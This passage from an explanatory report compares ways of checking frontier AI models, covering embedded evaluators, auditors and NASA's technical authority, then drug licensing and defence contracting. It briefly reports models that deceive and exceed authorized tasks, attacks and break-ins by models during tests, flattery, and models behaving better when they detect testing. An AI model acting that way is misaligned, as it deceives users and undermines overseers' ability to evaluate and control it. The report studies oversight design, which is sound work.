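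Outside checkers also hold confidential information that could leak. METR receives such information from several competing developers, and a leak could reveal to each how far ahead the others are. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Unreleased models have code names, and only the researchers directly involved know which developer they come from. In 2026, attackers stole an access key for public models from METR and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

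### Three researchers lose their jobs

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

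The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press.

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have allowed the researchers to talk to METR but forbidden them to share some of what they told METR. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing what the researchers said and what the rules were.

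The dispute shows a drawback of placing the checker in another organization. An employee can mention a worrying test result to a colleague without breaking any rule, but the same remark to someone at METR may disclose confidential information, and the employee has to consider whether they could lose their job over it. California protects staff who warn of catastrophic danger, but many useful remarks are only hunches, like the GPT-4o testers' sense that the model felt slightly off.

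OpenAI's November terms formalize this boundary. Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives managers some control over whether Apollo can use what their staff say as evidence. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

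### Auditors and board committees

A checker employed by the company avoids part of this problem. Most large companies already have internal auditors, who examine whether controls work. They report to the board, so the managers they examine cannot simply suppress their findings. The chief auditor proposes a plan of work and the board approves it.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI at three levels. Auditors can examine the model, for example by checking whether tests for dangerous abilities measure what they should. They can also examine the systems around it, such as those for controlling access to weights and responding to incidents, or how the company makes decisions, including who can approve a release and who can override an objection. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger,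 but it costs the most and goes out of date fastest.

For example, an auditor could list every test or launch in the past year and ask to see the safety board's approval of each. Such a check at Microsoft in 2022 could have shown whether the Indian trial of GPT-4 had approval.

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss three releases. Auditors also struggle to be independent because they depend on the company for their pay and careers. The paper suggests that an internal chief auditor could bring in outside specialists, whose access to secrets would depend on what they need. Such auditors give the board evidence but do not decide on releases.

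A board safety committee can make decisions, and OpenAI's can halt a release, but such a committee usually knows only what managers tell it. Altman reportedly did not tell OpenAI's directors about the trial in India. Transluce's terms address this weakness by giving OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee Transluce's unredacted findings and by letting Transluce take concerns straight to the committee if it cannot settle them with managers. The public will see less than the committee, but the committee has the power to act on the findings.

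### What NASA changed after Columbia

NASA tried to give its own engineers the power to refuse. In January 2003, foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and damaged the shuttle's wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke apart while returning to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

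The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that the shuttle program's managers controlled the schedule, the budget and exceptions to the technical rules. It also found that the safety staff depended on the program for funding, and that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

The board recommended an independent technical authority within NASA. It would control the technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would decide what counted as an abnormal event and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

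NASA set up a version of this. Its engineering, safety and medical authorities can now appeal outside the program they oversee, all the way to NASA's administrator, who has the final say. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They recorded their objections but did not appeal further, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

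That outcome does not prove Griffin right, because even risky launches usually succeed. But he had to make the decision himself, with the objections on record. Under a similar rule at OpenAI, only the technical authority could have exempted a model from safety review, and Mira Murati could have asked to see the authority's signature instead of relying on Altman's word.

NASA is a public agency with no shareholders, and for most of the shuttle's life it had no rival. An AI company would find it harder to protect a technical authority's budget, because every chip and engineer could be working on the next model instead.

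### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

An integrated company can sometimes hold back a product even when its safety work is not independent. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

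This counts against the claim that a company with products will always choose to release a model. It also gives some support to the case for safety staff staying inside the company, since the company held the model back because of its own tests.

However, the decision may not have cost OpenAI much. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A delay of a month or two costs a company much less when its customers already have a leading model than when a rival is ahead. The faults were also bad for business, because few companies would trust an agent that misleads them and exceeds its instructions. A better test of a company's restraint would be a model that was safe for its customers but could help a stranger make a virus.

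OpenAI might have decided differently in a quieter year. It was under unusual scrutiny after its models' attack on Hugging Face, and Congress was questioning developers about such incidents that same month. Outsiders hear about the models a company holds back much more readily than about the doubts it overcomes before a release, so they cannot calculate how often OpenAI chooses caution. Shelving a product also does not stop staff from using the model internally.

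### The powers a checker needs

Suppose a test on Friday suggests that a model due for release on Monday lies about what it has done. Under the 2026 terms, an embedded evaluator who saw the result could warn managers and later publish a report, probably after the release. An internal auditor could tell the board, if its members were reachable over the weekend. A technical authority like NASA's could refuse to sign, and the release would wait until someone senior enough overruled the refusal. The technical authority would have the most effect on Monday's decision, despite being an ordinary employee of the organization.

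The power to delay a release therefore matters more than a separate employer. For that power to work, no release should go ahead without the checker's signature. The checker also needs standing access, rather than access requested case by case, because a signature means little from someone who has seen only the favorable tests. The checker's budget and job must not depend on the managers who want to launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that Apollo's own work may achieve little if the findings carry little weight in decisions.

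Publication matters most when the head of an organization overrules an objection. Griffin's decision became public, but a chief executive could do the same quietly. An outside evaluator with the right to report every overruled objection, even with the technical details removed, would make that harder. The best arrangement would probably have someone inside the company with the power to delay and someone outside it with the right to publish. Staff should be free to talk to both.

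Independent checkers would not remove a company's commercial reason to rush, so they would have to resist that pressure at every release. A full split is meant to weaken the pressure itself. But a laboratory without products would still need much the same checkers for its internal models, and a company can add them without giving up its customers or revenue.

Developers grant most of these powers voluntarily and can withdraw them, which is the remaining weakness. A law could require access, protect evaluators' funding and bar companies from firing staff for speaking to evaluators within agreed rules. Anthropic has promised to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. EconoTimes's description of the proposal does not mention a power to delay a release.

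## What does drug development show?

Drug companies have divided research from selling for decades. Since Genentech, the first biotechnology company, opened in 1976, thousands of small firms have set out to discover drugs, and many have licensed them to large companies that test and sell them. The drug industry has far more experience than the AI industry with laboratories that license their discoveries to other companies. But companies need a regulator's approval to sell a new drug, so drug safety may owe more to the regulator than to the division of work between companies.

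### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Researchers first test a new compound on animals. Phase I then tests mainly for safety, usually in fewer than 30 people. Phase II tests safety and benefit in up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III may involve thousands. If the results are good, the company applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell the drug. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) cites average costs of about $15 million, $24 million and $86 million for the three phases, in 2000 dollars.

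Few small firms can pay for all of this, and Sytch and Bubenzer (2008) add that many lack the knowledge and reputation to bring a drug to market alone. A large company typically pays the small firm up front, funds the research, makes further payments as the drug reaches set milestones, and pays a royalty on sales. Of the 691 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1963 and 1999, sellers obtained 38 percent through a licence.

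Like an AI laboratory that licenses its models, the small drug firm knows its product best and depends on a few rich customers. But the buyer often takes over the large trials and the application for approval, so it produces most of the safety evidence. An AI laboratory that copied this arrangement would hand over its model with much of the safety testing still to be done.

### Money and control

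A licence for an unfinished drug has to settle who will make many later decisions. Lerner and Merges identified 25 rights that such a contract can give the funding company, including the right to market the drug alone and the right to shelve the project. Shelving a drug is the closest equivalent to holding back a model. Across 200 alliances, Lerner and Merges found that richer research firms keep more control, as Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts.

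One of their case studies shows how much control a company may give up when it runs short of cash. In January 1978 ALZA, which developed new ways of delivering drugs into the body, had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned. The Swiss company Ciba-Geigy rescued it in return for eight of the eleven seats on its board, 80 percent of the votes, a veto over other alliances and the right to license anything ALZA made. Microsoft never had that much formal power over OpenAI. Yet ALZA's researchers worked around Ciba-Geigy's managers or ignored them, and in 1981 Ciba-Geigy agreed to sell back its stake.

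In 1991 ImmuLogic, which was developing allergy drugs, feared that a large partner would drag out talks until ImmuLogic ran low on money. It sold shares to the public in May before signing with Marion Merrell Dow in December, and it kept an equal say in planning American marketing. When neither side is desperate for a deal, each can also get control of the work it does better. Under a 1992 agreement with Eli Lilly, the research firm Repligen kept much of the control over developing its lead drug, while Lilly, which had far more sales experience, controlled marketing.

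*Do equity financing cycles matter?* (Lerner, Shane and Tsai, 2003) examined the outcomes of 200 such agreements signed between 1980 and 1995. When biotechnology firms could raise little money from the stock market, their agreements more often gave most of the control to the larger partner, and these agreements were significantly less successful than others. Firms that had to sign in bad years may have had weaker drugs to begin with, but the 2000 version of the paper, by Lerner and Tsai, found the poor results specifically in agreements that were signed when money was scarce and gave the large partner control. The two sides were also unusually likely to renegotiate these agreements once markets recovered.

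Lerner and Malmendier's later study of 584 research agreements suggests that cash is only part of the explanation. It found that funders tended to get broad rights, including the right to end the agreement, when the two sides could not specify a lead drug in advance. A frontier laboratory can rarely describe its next model's abilities in advance, so even a fairly rich one may have to give a funder broad rights. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods as well as its models fit this pattern.

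An AI laboratory that wants to keep control of release decisions should therefore look for a partner before it needs the money. If it can't wait, it could ask for a clause that returns specific powers to it once its finances improve.

### Do laboratories license out their weaker products?

The owner of a used car knows its faults better than a buyer does. If buyers expect most cars on sale to be bad ("lemons"), they offer low prices, which gives owners of good cars less reason to sell. The same could happen with drugs if research firms kept their best ones and licensed out the rest.

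Gary Pisano of Harvard Business School found evidence of this in a 1997 study of 260 biotechnology projects, in which drugs developed in-house did better than licensed ones. Neuberger, Oraiopoulos and Drakeman object in *Lemons, or Squeezed for Resources?* (2017) that he counted each disease a drug might treat as a separate product, although biotechnology firms rarely license a drug one disease at a time.

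Arora, Gambardella and colleagues (2009), in *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, also counted each disease separately but found the opposite. They followed 3,311 American projects that began animal testing between 1980 and 1994, and estimated how promising each firm's compounds were and how willing the firm was to take risks on them. Compounds licensed before human trials were about as likely to succeed as those that firms kept.

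Neuberger and his colleagues used the records of 170 biotechnology firms from 1980 to 2012, counting each drug once and comparing drugs at the same stage. Of drugs licensed in Phase I, 23 percent reached the market, compared with 21 percent of drugs developed in-house from that phase. For Phase II the figures were 29 and 30 percent. The Phase I comparison included only 48 licensed drugs, so it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. One of the three researchers also had financial interests in biotechnology companies. Still, two studies with different methods found no sign that licensed drugs were worse.

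Neuberger and colleagues give two explanations. First, research firms often license their best drugs because they can't afford to finish developing them. Second, both sides face so much uncertainty that the seller's extra knowledge is worth little. In 2008, for example, Lundbeck paid $100 million for the European rights to an Alzheimer's drug that failed its final trial six weeks later. Buyers can also inspect the detailed data that the FDA requires firms to collect from every human trial. They may repeat important experiments, read laboratory notebooks and check individual patients' records.

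A company that licenses an AI model from a laboratory has no equivalent set of records to inspect, because the laboratory largely chooses its own tests. If a regulator required every developer to keep the same test records, it would be harder to license out a model with hidden faults, so good regulation could make a split workable.

### Firms with only one product

Dropping a bad product is harder for a company that has no others to sell, because it may have to close. Guedj and Scharfstein studied how this affects companies' judgement, using data on 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing on people between 1990 and 2002. They treated companies with less than $30 million in revenue as early-stage. Most of these had one or two drugs in development and none on the market.

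In their model, a company that cares only about the value of its drugs moves one to Phase II if

pX − I ≥ A

Here p is the chance that Phase II succeeds, X is the value of success, I is the cost of the trial and A is what the company could get by selling the compound now. The manager of a single-product firm also gains a private benefit b from keeping the project alive, and goes ahead if

pX − I + b ≥ A

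Suppose success is worth $200 million, the trial costs $24 million and the compound would sell for $4 million. The company should go ahead if the chance of success is at least 14 percent. A manager who values the job at $10 million would go ahead at 9 percent.

The results fit the model. The table shows how each group of drugs progressed through the trials. The last row covers early-stage firms with at least $30 million in cash.

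| Type of firm | Moved from Phase I to Phase II | Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | Moved on to Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 45.3% | 12% | 34.9% |
| Early-stage | 61.4% | 6% | 13.6% |
| Early-stage with large cash reserves | 75.6% | 4% | 3.2% |

Early-stage firms with plenty of cash had the worst results, and only one of their 31 Phase II drugs went on to Phase III. Guedj and Scharfstein found little difference in originality between the drugs of early-stage and mature firms, and the drugs that early-stage firms launched sold less. This makes it less likely that early-stage firms were taking sensible risks on unusually original or valuable drugs. Having an outside partner did not seem to help, since the nearly two-thirds of early-stage firms' drugs that had one advanced at almost the same rate as the rest.

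Arora and colleagues partly confirm this. Their estimates imply that younger biotechnology firms would start human trials for a compound with about a 3 percent chance of success, whereas established drug companies required about 13 percent. The difference is only weakly statistically significant. Younger firms still took a smaller share of their compounds into human trials, because their compounds looked weaker. Poor incentives may explain their lower success, but these firms may also have been less skilled or faced harder regulatory tests.

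These findings weaken the case for a laboratory with a large endowment. An endowment frees the laboratory from pressure to please customers, but also from investors who might refuse to fund a bad project. Safe Superintelligence, with one planned product and billions of dollars, resembles the cash-rich firms in the table. OpenAI was closer to the mature firms, because it had another leading model to sell when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. However, the study measures whether managers give up on a failing product, which is not quite the same as whether they hold back a dangerous one. Pushing a weak drug into another trial mostly wastes money and patients' time.

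Large companies also find it hard to stop developing a drug. Guenzel and Liu (2024) found in *Excess Commitment in R&D* that companies became much less likely to drop a drug when its trial finished late for reasons apparently unrelated to the drug's quality. The effect was stronger when the chief executive had started the project or had pay that depended more on the share price. It did not predict more side effects in drugs that reached the market.

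Buyers can be hasty too. Hermosilla's *Rushed Innovation* (2021) examined large companies whose drugs had failed in Phase III. Their licensing roughly doubled in the following year, and the drugs they licensed in that period were about 10 percent less likely to reach the market than others, according to Hermosilla's summary in Clinical Researcher (2020). This may be partly because rushed contracts left important matters unsettled. An AI product company could likewise license a model too hastily after its own had disappointed.

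### What keeps unsafe drugs off the market?

Among new drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1993 and 2004, those based on licensed molecules were less likely to face safety recalls or withdrawal than those developed in-house. This may be because specialised research firms find safer molecules, or because buyers choose the safest ones on offer. The FDA reviewed both groups, so the comparison can't show how licensed drugs would have done without a regulator.

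The German company Grünenthal developed thalidomide as a sedative and licensed it to Distillers in Britain and Richardson-Merrell in the United States. Britain did not then require approval before sale, and Distillers began selling the drug in 1958. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly asked for more evidence of safety, and the drug never went on sale. Hundreds of British children were born with damaged limbs, compared with 17 known cases in the United States.

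In both countries one company had developed the drug and another wanted to sell it, so the division between companies does not explain the difference. Some of the American cases occurred because Richardson-Merrell had given doctors samples for testing, which the law then allowed with little supervision. The rule left a gap because it covered only commercial sale. A release rule for AI would leave a similar gap if it exempted small public trials like Microsoft's in India.

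Even a strong regulator misses some dangers. *How safe are new drugs?* counts 528 new drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009, of which 22 later left the market, 19 for safety reasons. Deadlines may make this worse. A 1992 US law set deadlines for the FDA's reviews. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that between 1993 and 2004, a new drug was 2.7 times as likely to win approval in the two months before its deadline as in the two months after, and that drugs approved just before the deadline had more safety problems later.

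In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020), Cohen, Gurun and Li found similar surges in approvals in several countries in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and the drugs approved in those surges again caused more harm. Grabowski and Wang, by contrast, linked serious side effects to how novel a drug was and how soon it reached the United States after its launch abroad, but not to the length of the FDA's review. These results are compatible if last-minute decisions are worse than quick ones. An AI regulator with a fixed period for reviewing each model could also make worse decisions near its deadlines.

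#### Companies that run trials for others

Drug companies often hire contract research organizations, which recruit clinics, monitor trials and collect data for a fee. These organizations don't own the drug, so they gain little directly from its approval, but they want more work from the companies that hire them. US rules let a drug company transfer its duties to such an organization only in writing, and any duty the contract leaves out stays with the drug company. An AI industry that separated research from deployment would need similarly clear responsibilities.

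The rule does not guarantee that a warning will reach the people who decide. In 2001 the drug company Aventis hired the contractor PPD to help run a trial of the antibiotic Ketek in about 24,000 patients. A doctor in Alabama invented data for the trial and later went to prison. A former PPD employee told Congress that she had seen signs of fraud during the trial and that both companies knew. Aventis, which denied knowing, gave the results to the FDA. The agency's own investigators found the fraud, and the FDA later approved Ketek based on other evidence.

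#### Boards that can see the results early

In most large trials, neither the patients nor the drug company knows who is taking the drug and who is taking the alternative. An independent data monitoring board, usually of outside doctors and statisticians, can see each group's results while the trial is running. If one group is doing much worse, the board can recommend stopping. The company normally makes the final decision and often pays the board's members, but it would have trouble explaining to the regulator why it ignored the board's recommendation.

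*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* describes two trials of similar drugs for anaemia in cancer patients. In the epoetin trial, an independent committee noticed that the drug was linked to deaths and tumour growth, and ended the trial. The darbepoetin trial had no such committee, and the manufacturer's statisticians analysed the results. Two trials are too few to show how much difference these committees make in general, but the epoetin committee had more influence than the evaluators embedded in AI companies, who have no formal role in stopping a model.

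#### Who pays for the evidence

Company funding is associated with more favourable reported results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), part of the Cochrane series of reviews that pool medical evidence by strict methods, combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. The evidence was too uncertain to show whether reported harms differed.

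Standard checks for flaws in a study's design did not explain the gap. A company can run a careful trial but compare its drug with a weak competitor, or publish only the better results. Separating research from sales would not remove this bias, because a small firm hoping to license its drug wants good results as much as the company that will sell it. An AI laboratory that tests the model it hopes to license would have the same conflict of interest. Publicly funded tests would address this conflict more directly, provided the testers also chose what to test.

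#### Vioxx

Merck developed, tested and sold the painkiller Vioxx, so the case seems to count against combining research and sales in one company. The FDA approved the drug in 1999. The following year, a Merck trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients found several times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks or naproxen lowered it. The published paper also left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, which Merck said had happened after the cut-off date for the analysis.

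Merck gave the results to the FDA in 2000, but the label did not include the new heart information until April 2002, because the agency at the time had to negotiate such wording with companies. Vioxx stayed on sale until September 2004, when Merck withdrew it after the outside board monitoring another trial recommended ending that trial early. In that trial, 46 patients taking Vioxx suffered heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 in a placebo group of about the same size. An FDA scientist and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

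Merck had a strong reason to doubt the bad news about Vioxx, which sold about $2.5 billion a year. A separate research firm earning a royalty on those sales would have had a similar but weaker reason. Dividing the work between two companies did not prevent selective reporting on Celebrex, a rival painkiller that Searle developed and marketed with Pfizer. The published report of its main safety trial gave only the first six months of data, although longer and less favourable results existed.

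Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits over Vioxx, roughly two years of the drug's sales, so the prospect of paying for harm had not made the company cautious enough. An earlier placebo trial focused on the heart would probably have helped most. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require further studies and label changes after approval. An AI regulator would need similar powers, because some faults appear only after release.

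### How far the comparison applies to AI

A drug usually harms few people before it goes on sale, because few people have taken it and a drug in storage cannot hurt anyone outside its trials. The harm to trial participants can still be severe. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure within hours of taking an experimental drug from TeGenero, a small German firm that had hired a contractor to run the trial. All six survived. TeGenero had only limited insurance and became insolvent within months, which illustrates the danger of giving responsibility to a laboratory too small to pay for an accident.

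AI models lack this safeguard, as the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests showed, so approval before sale would come too late to prevent some of the worst dangers. Drug law partly addresses this problem by requiring a company to get the regulator's permission before its first human trial as well as before sale. The closest equivalent for AI would be requiring permission to train a very capable model or to use it internally.

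Drug trials also measure defined outcomes, such as whether a tumour shrinks or a patient has a heart attack. Some AI tests come close, such as AISI's counts of how often a model breaks into a simulated network. But a general-purpose model has so many uses that testers can miss problems. Nobody at OpenAI had thought to test GPT-4o for flattery, for example. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better, which a drug can't do. And a drug's formula stays the same after approval, whereas developers often update their models. In Guedj and Scharfstein's sample, an average of 25 months passed between the start of Phase I and the start of Phase II. AI developers release major models every few months, so an AI regulator would have to work much faster or approve a developer's methods instead of each model.

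Patents make drug licensing practical. A research firm can show a buyer its molecule and its data because the buyer cannot legally copy a patented drug. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is one reason buyers can judge licensed drugs well. Patents protect AI models poorly. A company can patent some methods, but rivals may easily use similar ones undetected. Developers therefore rely mainly on secrecy and contracts, which limits what they can safely show a buyer.

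A drug patent also lasts about twenty years from filing, so a drug can still be valuable after years of testing. A frontier model may lose much of its value within months as rivals catch up, which makes both the laboratory and its licensee less willing to wait for long testing.

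## What does defence contracting show?

Governments often need technical advice from the companies that build their weapons, because few other people understand the work. A company that both advises and builds can steer the buyer towards its own products. Since the 1950s the US government has tried to keep the two roles separate. The manufacturers it separated from its advisers kept doing their own research, so its experience is more relevant to who should judge a frontier model than to who should sell one.

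### The company that could not build missiles

Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge left Hughes Aircraft in September 1953 and founded the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation with money from Thompson Products, which made car and aircraft parts. They started with four employees, according to the space-history website Astronautics Now. Almost at once the Air Force needed them for an intercontinental nuclear missile. In an interview for NASA (1999), Ramo called the program's arrival "startling and sudden, out of the blue".

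In February 1954 a committee of scientists urged the Air Force to build the Atlas missile quickly. Neither the Air Force nor any manufacturer had enough skilled people to manage the whole project, so the Air Force hired Ramo-Wooldridge for "systems engineering and technical direction". The firm worked out what each part of the missile had to do, checked that the parts would fit together, and told the manufacturers what to change. Convair, which was already developing Atlas and had hoped to run the project itself, built the missile under Ramo-Wooldridge's supervision.

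Ramo-Wooldridge saw the designs, costs and failures of every manufacturer it supervised. If it had also sold missile parts, it could have copied a rival's design or written requirements that only its own product met. Its contract therefore barred it from making hardware for the missiles it oversaw.

The ban became less convincing as Ramo-Wooldridge grew closer to its backer, Thompson Products. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Ramo-Wooldridge turned its missile division into a subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories, with the retired general Jimmy Doolittle as chairman. In 1958 Ramo-Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products to form Thompson Ramo Wooldridge, later TRW. The merged company made parts and also owned the laboratory that supervised other manufacturers. The laboratory had also begun building spacecraft, including the Pioneer probes of 1958.

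Competitors objected that their secrets might reach Thompson's factories. A House subcommittee chaired by Chet Holifield held hearings in 1959, and its parent committee recommended turning the laboratory into a nonprofit. In June 1960 the Air Force instead sponsored a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, and many of the laboratory's engineers moved there. Aerospace took over the Air Force's space work and planning for future missiles. Space Technology Laboratories kept advising on the Atlas, Titan and Minuteman missiles, because changing advisers mid-program would have been risky. But it could now compete for spacecraft contracts.

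| Step | Problem it solved | Problem it created |
|---|---|---|
| Hire Ramo-Wooldridge, 1954 | The Air Force lacked engineers to direct the project | A private firm saw its potential rivals' secrets |
| Ban it from making missile hardware | It could not profit by favouring its own parts | It had to give up the larger profits of manufacturing |
| Put the missile work in a subsidiary | The advisers had their own board | The parent still gained from both advice and hardware |
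| Found Aerospace, 1960 | The new adviser had no owners to enrich | It depended on the Air Force for its income |
| Let Space Technology Laboratories bid for spacecraft | The firm could use its skills commercially | Some of the government's best advisers became sellers |

A subsidiary with a respected chairman did not satisfy the rivals, who objected to what the group could do with their information, whether or not it had misused any. Competitors would probably have the same distrust of an AI developer that set up a separate testing subsidiary and asked them to submit their models.

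According to the Aerospace Corporation's *The History Of Aerospace*, the company soon helped develop the pilot safety program for Project Mercury, the first American program to put people in space, which made the Atlas rocket more reliable. Two early Atlas test flights for Mercury failed, but all four flights that carried astronauts succeeded. NASA and Convair also worked on the rocket, so Aerospace was not solely responsible for the improvement.

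Aerospace was a nonprofit, but in 1965 another House subcommittee still criticized its spending and its executives' pay. Nonprofit status also did not stop organizations from manufacturing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* reports that the Defense Department had $370 million in contracts with nonprofits in fiscal 1960, about a quarter of it with nonacademic organizations that could make hardware and only 6 percent with those that could not. The ban on building and the absence of shareholders are separate protections, and an AI evaluator might need both.

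### Research centers that may not compete

Aerospace became what is now called a federally funded research and development center. The government funds these centers, but a university, a nonprofit or a company runs them. An industrial firm may run one only as an autonomous organization or a clearly separate unit. A public AI laboratory could take this form.

*FAR Overhaul*, the current rewrite of the federal purchasing rules, gives these centers access to government staff and facilities and to suppliers' confidential data. In return, a center must work in the public interest, stay free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency. It may not use its special access to compete with private companies or bid against them for most federal contracts. It may not manufacture in quantity unless legislation allows it.

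The sponsoring agency must also keep the center's funding reasonably steady, check that its costs are reasonable, and have enough experts of its own to judge the work. Each agreement lasts up to five years, and before renewing it the agency must review whether it still needs the center. The agency may pay a negotiated fee on top of costs.

In Commanders Digest (1975), the Defense Department's research director described the usual arrangement as annual contracts awarded without competition. The department accepted some responsibility for keeping the centres stable. This frees a centre from looking for customers, but its staff depend on one agency for their jobs. They have little reason to favour a manufacturer and some reason not to embarrass the agency.

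The centers are also expensive. The Defense Department's centers received about $1.2 billion in fiscal 1995. That total follows from GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, which found that the centers spent about $83 million, or 7 percent of their funding, on subcontracts. The report also found that about 57 percent of the funding, or roughly $680 million, went to Aerospace and MITRE, another nonprofit that advises on large technical systems. The department paid an average of $181,000 for each member of the centers' technical staff.

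An AI center on these terms could examine several developers' secrets without selling a rival model. Letting such a center train frontier models itself would be harder, because a laboratory that has trained a model can serve it to thousands of users as soon as it has enough chips, whereas manufacturing a thousand missiles takes a factory. A ban on "quantity production" would have to be redefined, perhaps as a limit on how many people outside the government could use the model.

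### Advisers who may not build

Most government advisers are ordinary companies, so the government also has rules on organizational conflicts of interest. Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules* names three types of conflict. A contractor has unequal access to information if it sees a competitor's secrets through its government work. Its objectivity is impaired if it has to judge its own products. It creates biased ground rules if it helps write the requirements for a contract it then tries to win.

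All three conflicts of interest could arise in AI. Suppose a company tests developers' models for a government, helps write the safety standard, and also sells monitoring software. It could learn from its testing what rivals' software misses, recommend a standard that its own product meets, and be asked to judge whether that product works.

*Subpart 9.5* of the federal purchasing rules lists the kinds of work most likely to cause a conflict of interest. One is systems engineering and technical direction by a contractor that lacks overall responsibility for development or production, which was Ramo-Wooldridge's job. Agency heads can waive the general rules if applying them would not serve the government's interest.

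Major weapons programs have stricter rules, which the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026) restated, effective February 17, 2026. The department must get its advice on a weapon's overall design from a federally funded center or another source independent of the main contractor. A company that provides systems engineering and technical assistance may not help develop or produce the weapon as a contractor or major subcontractor. The ban also covers its affiliates, so a structure like Thompson Ramo Wooldridge's would not get around it.

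The ban has two gaps. First, a subcontract counts as major only if it is worth at least $55 million, or at least 10 percent of the main contract and above a minimum size. An adviser's sister company could therefore take a $50 million subcontract under a $1 billion contract. Second, although the ban cannot be waived, the head of the purchasing office can make an exception if the department needs a particular company's expertise and has a plan to keep that company's advice objective. AI regulators would probably have to consider such exceptions often, since the people who best understand a frontier model tend to work for the company that trained it.

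These rules are still changing, and the government has found it hard to define a conflict even though it is the only buyer and has seventy years of experience. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, reports that nearly all federal agencies already use the rewritten text. The council responsible for it published formal proposals on conflicts and research centers in September 2026 but gave no date for the final rules. The council had withdrawn an earlier attempt at clearer conflict rules in 2021 because so much time had passed. Congress separately ordered such rules in 2022, and Federal Register (2025) contains a proposal to carry out that order.

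### When the builder chooses what to build

By about 2000 the Coast Guard and the Army had fewer engineers and wanted to buy whole networks of ships, aircraft, vehicles and radios. Each hired a "lead system integrator", a company that would design the network, choose the suppliers and manage them. This undid much of the earlier separation.

In 2002 the Coast Guard hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for its Deepwater program, which was then expected to cost $17 billion over twenty years. The joint venture decided which equipment the Coast Guard needed and gave much of the work to its two parent companies. It also self-certified that some of the equipment met the requirements.

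The first large project was to lengthen the Coast Guard's 110-foot patrol boats to 123 feet. The contractors converted eight boats for nearly $100 million, but the hulls then buckled. The Coast Guard took all eight out of service in November 2006. Crews had been at sea in boats with weakened hulls, although none had sunk.

The National Security Cutter, a larger ship, is a better example of how a warning can fail. The Coast Guard's engineers told the program's managers in December 2002 that the structure might not last the thirty years the Coast Guard wanted. The managers nevertheless authorized construction in June 2004. In 2007 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the engineers had no power to make the contractor change the design. The Coast Guard later had to strengthen the first two ships and redesign the rest.

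GAO had warned about the program's oversight in 2004. It found that the Coast Guard had rated the joint venture's first year "very good", despite recorded problems with cost, schedule and performance, and had paid it $4.0 million of a possible $4.6 million bonus. The Coast Guard had too few experts to judge the work, and the scores it used to set the bonus were largely unsupported. In 2007 the Coast Guard announced that it would take over as integrator, and in 2010 Congress barred it from giving that role to private companies, with some exceptions.

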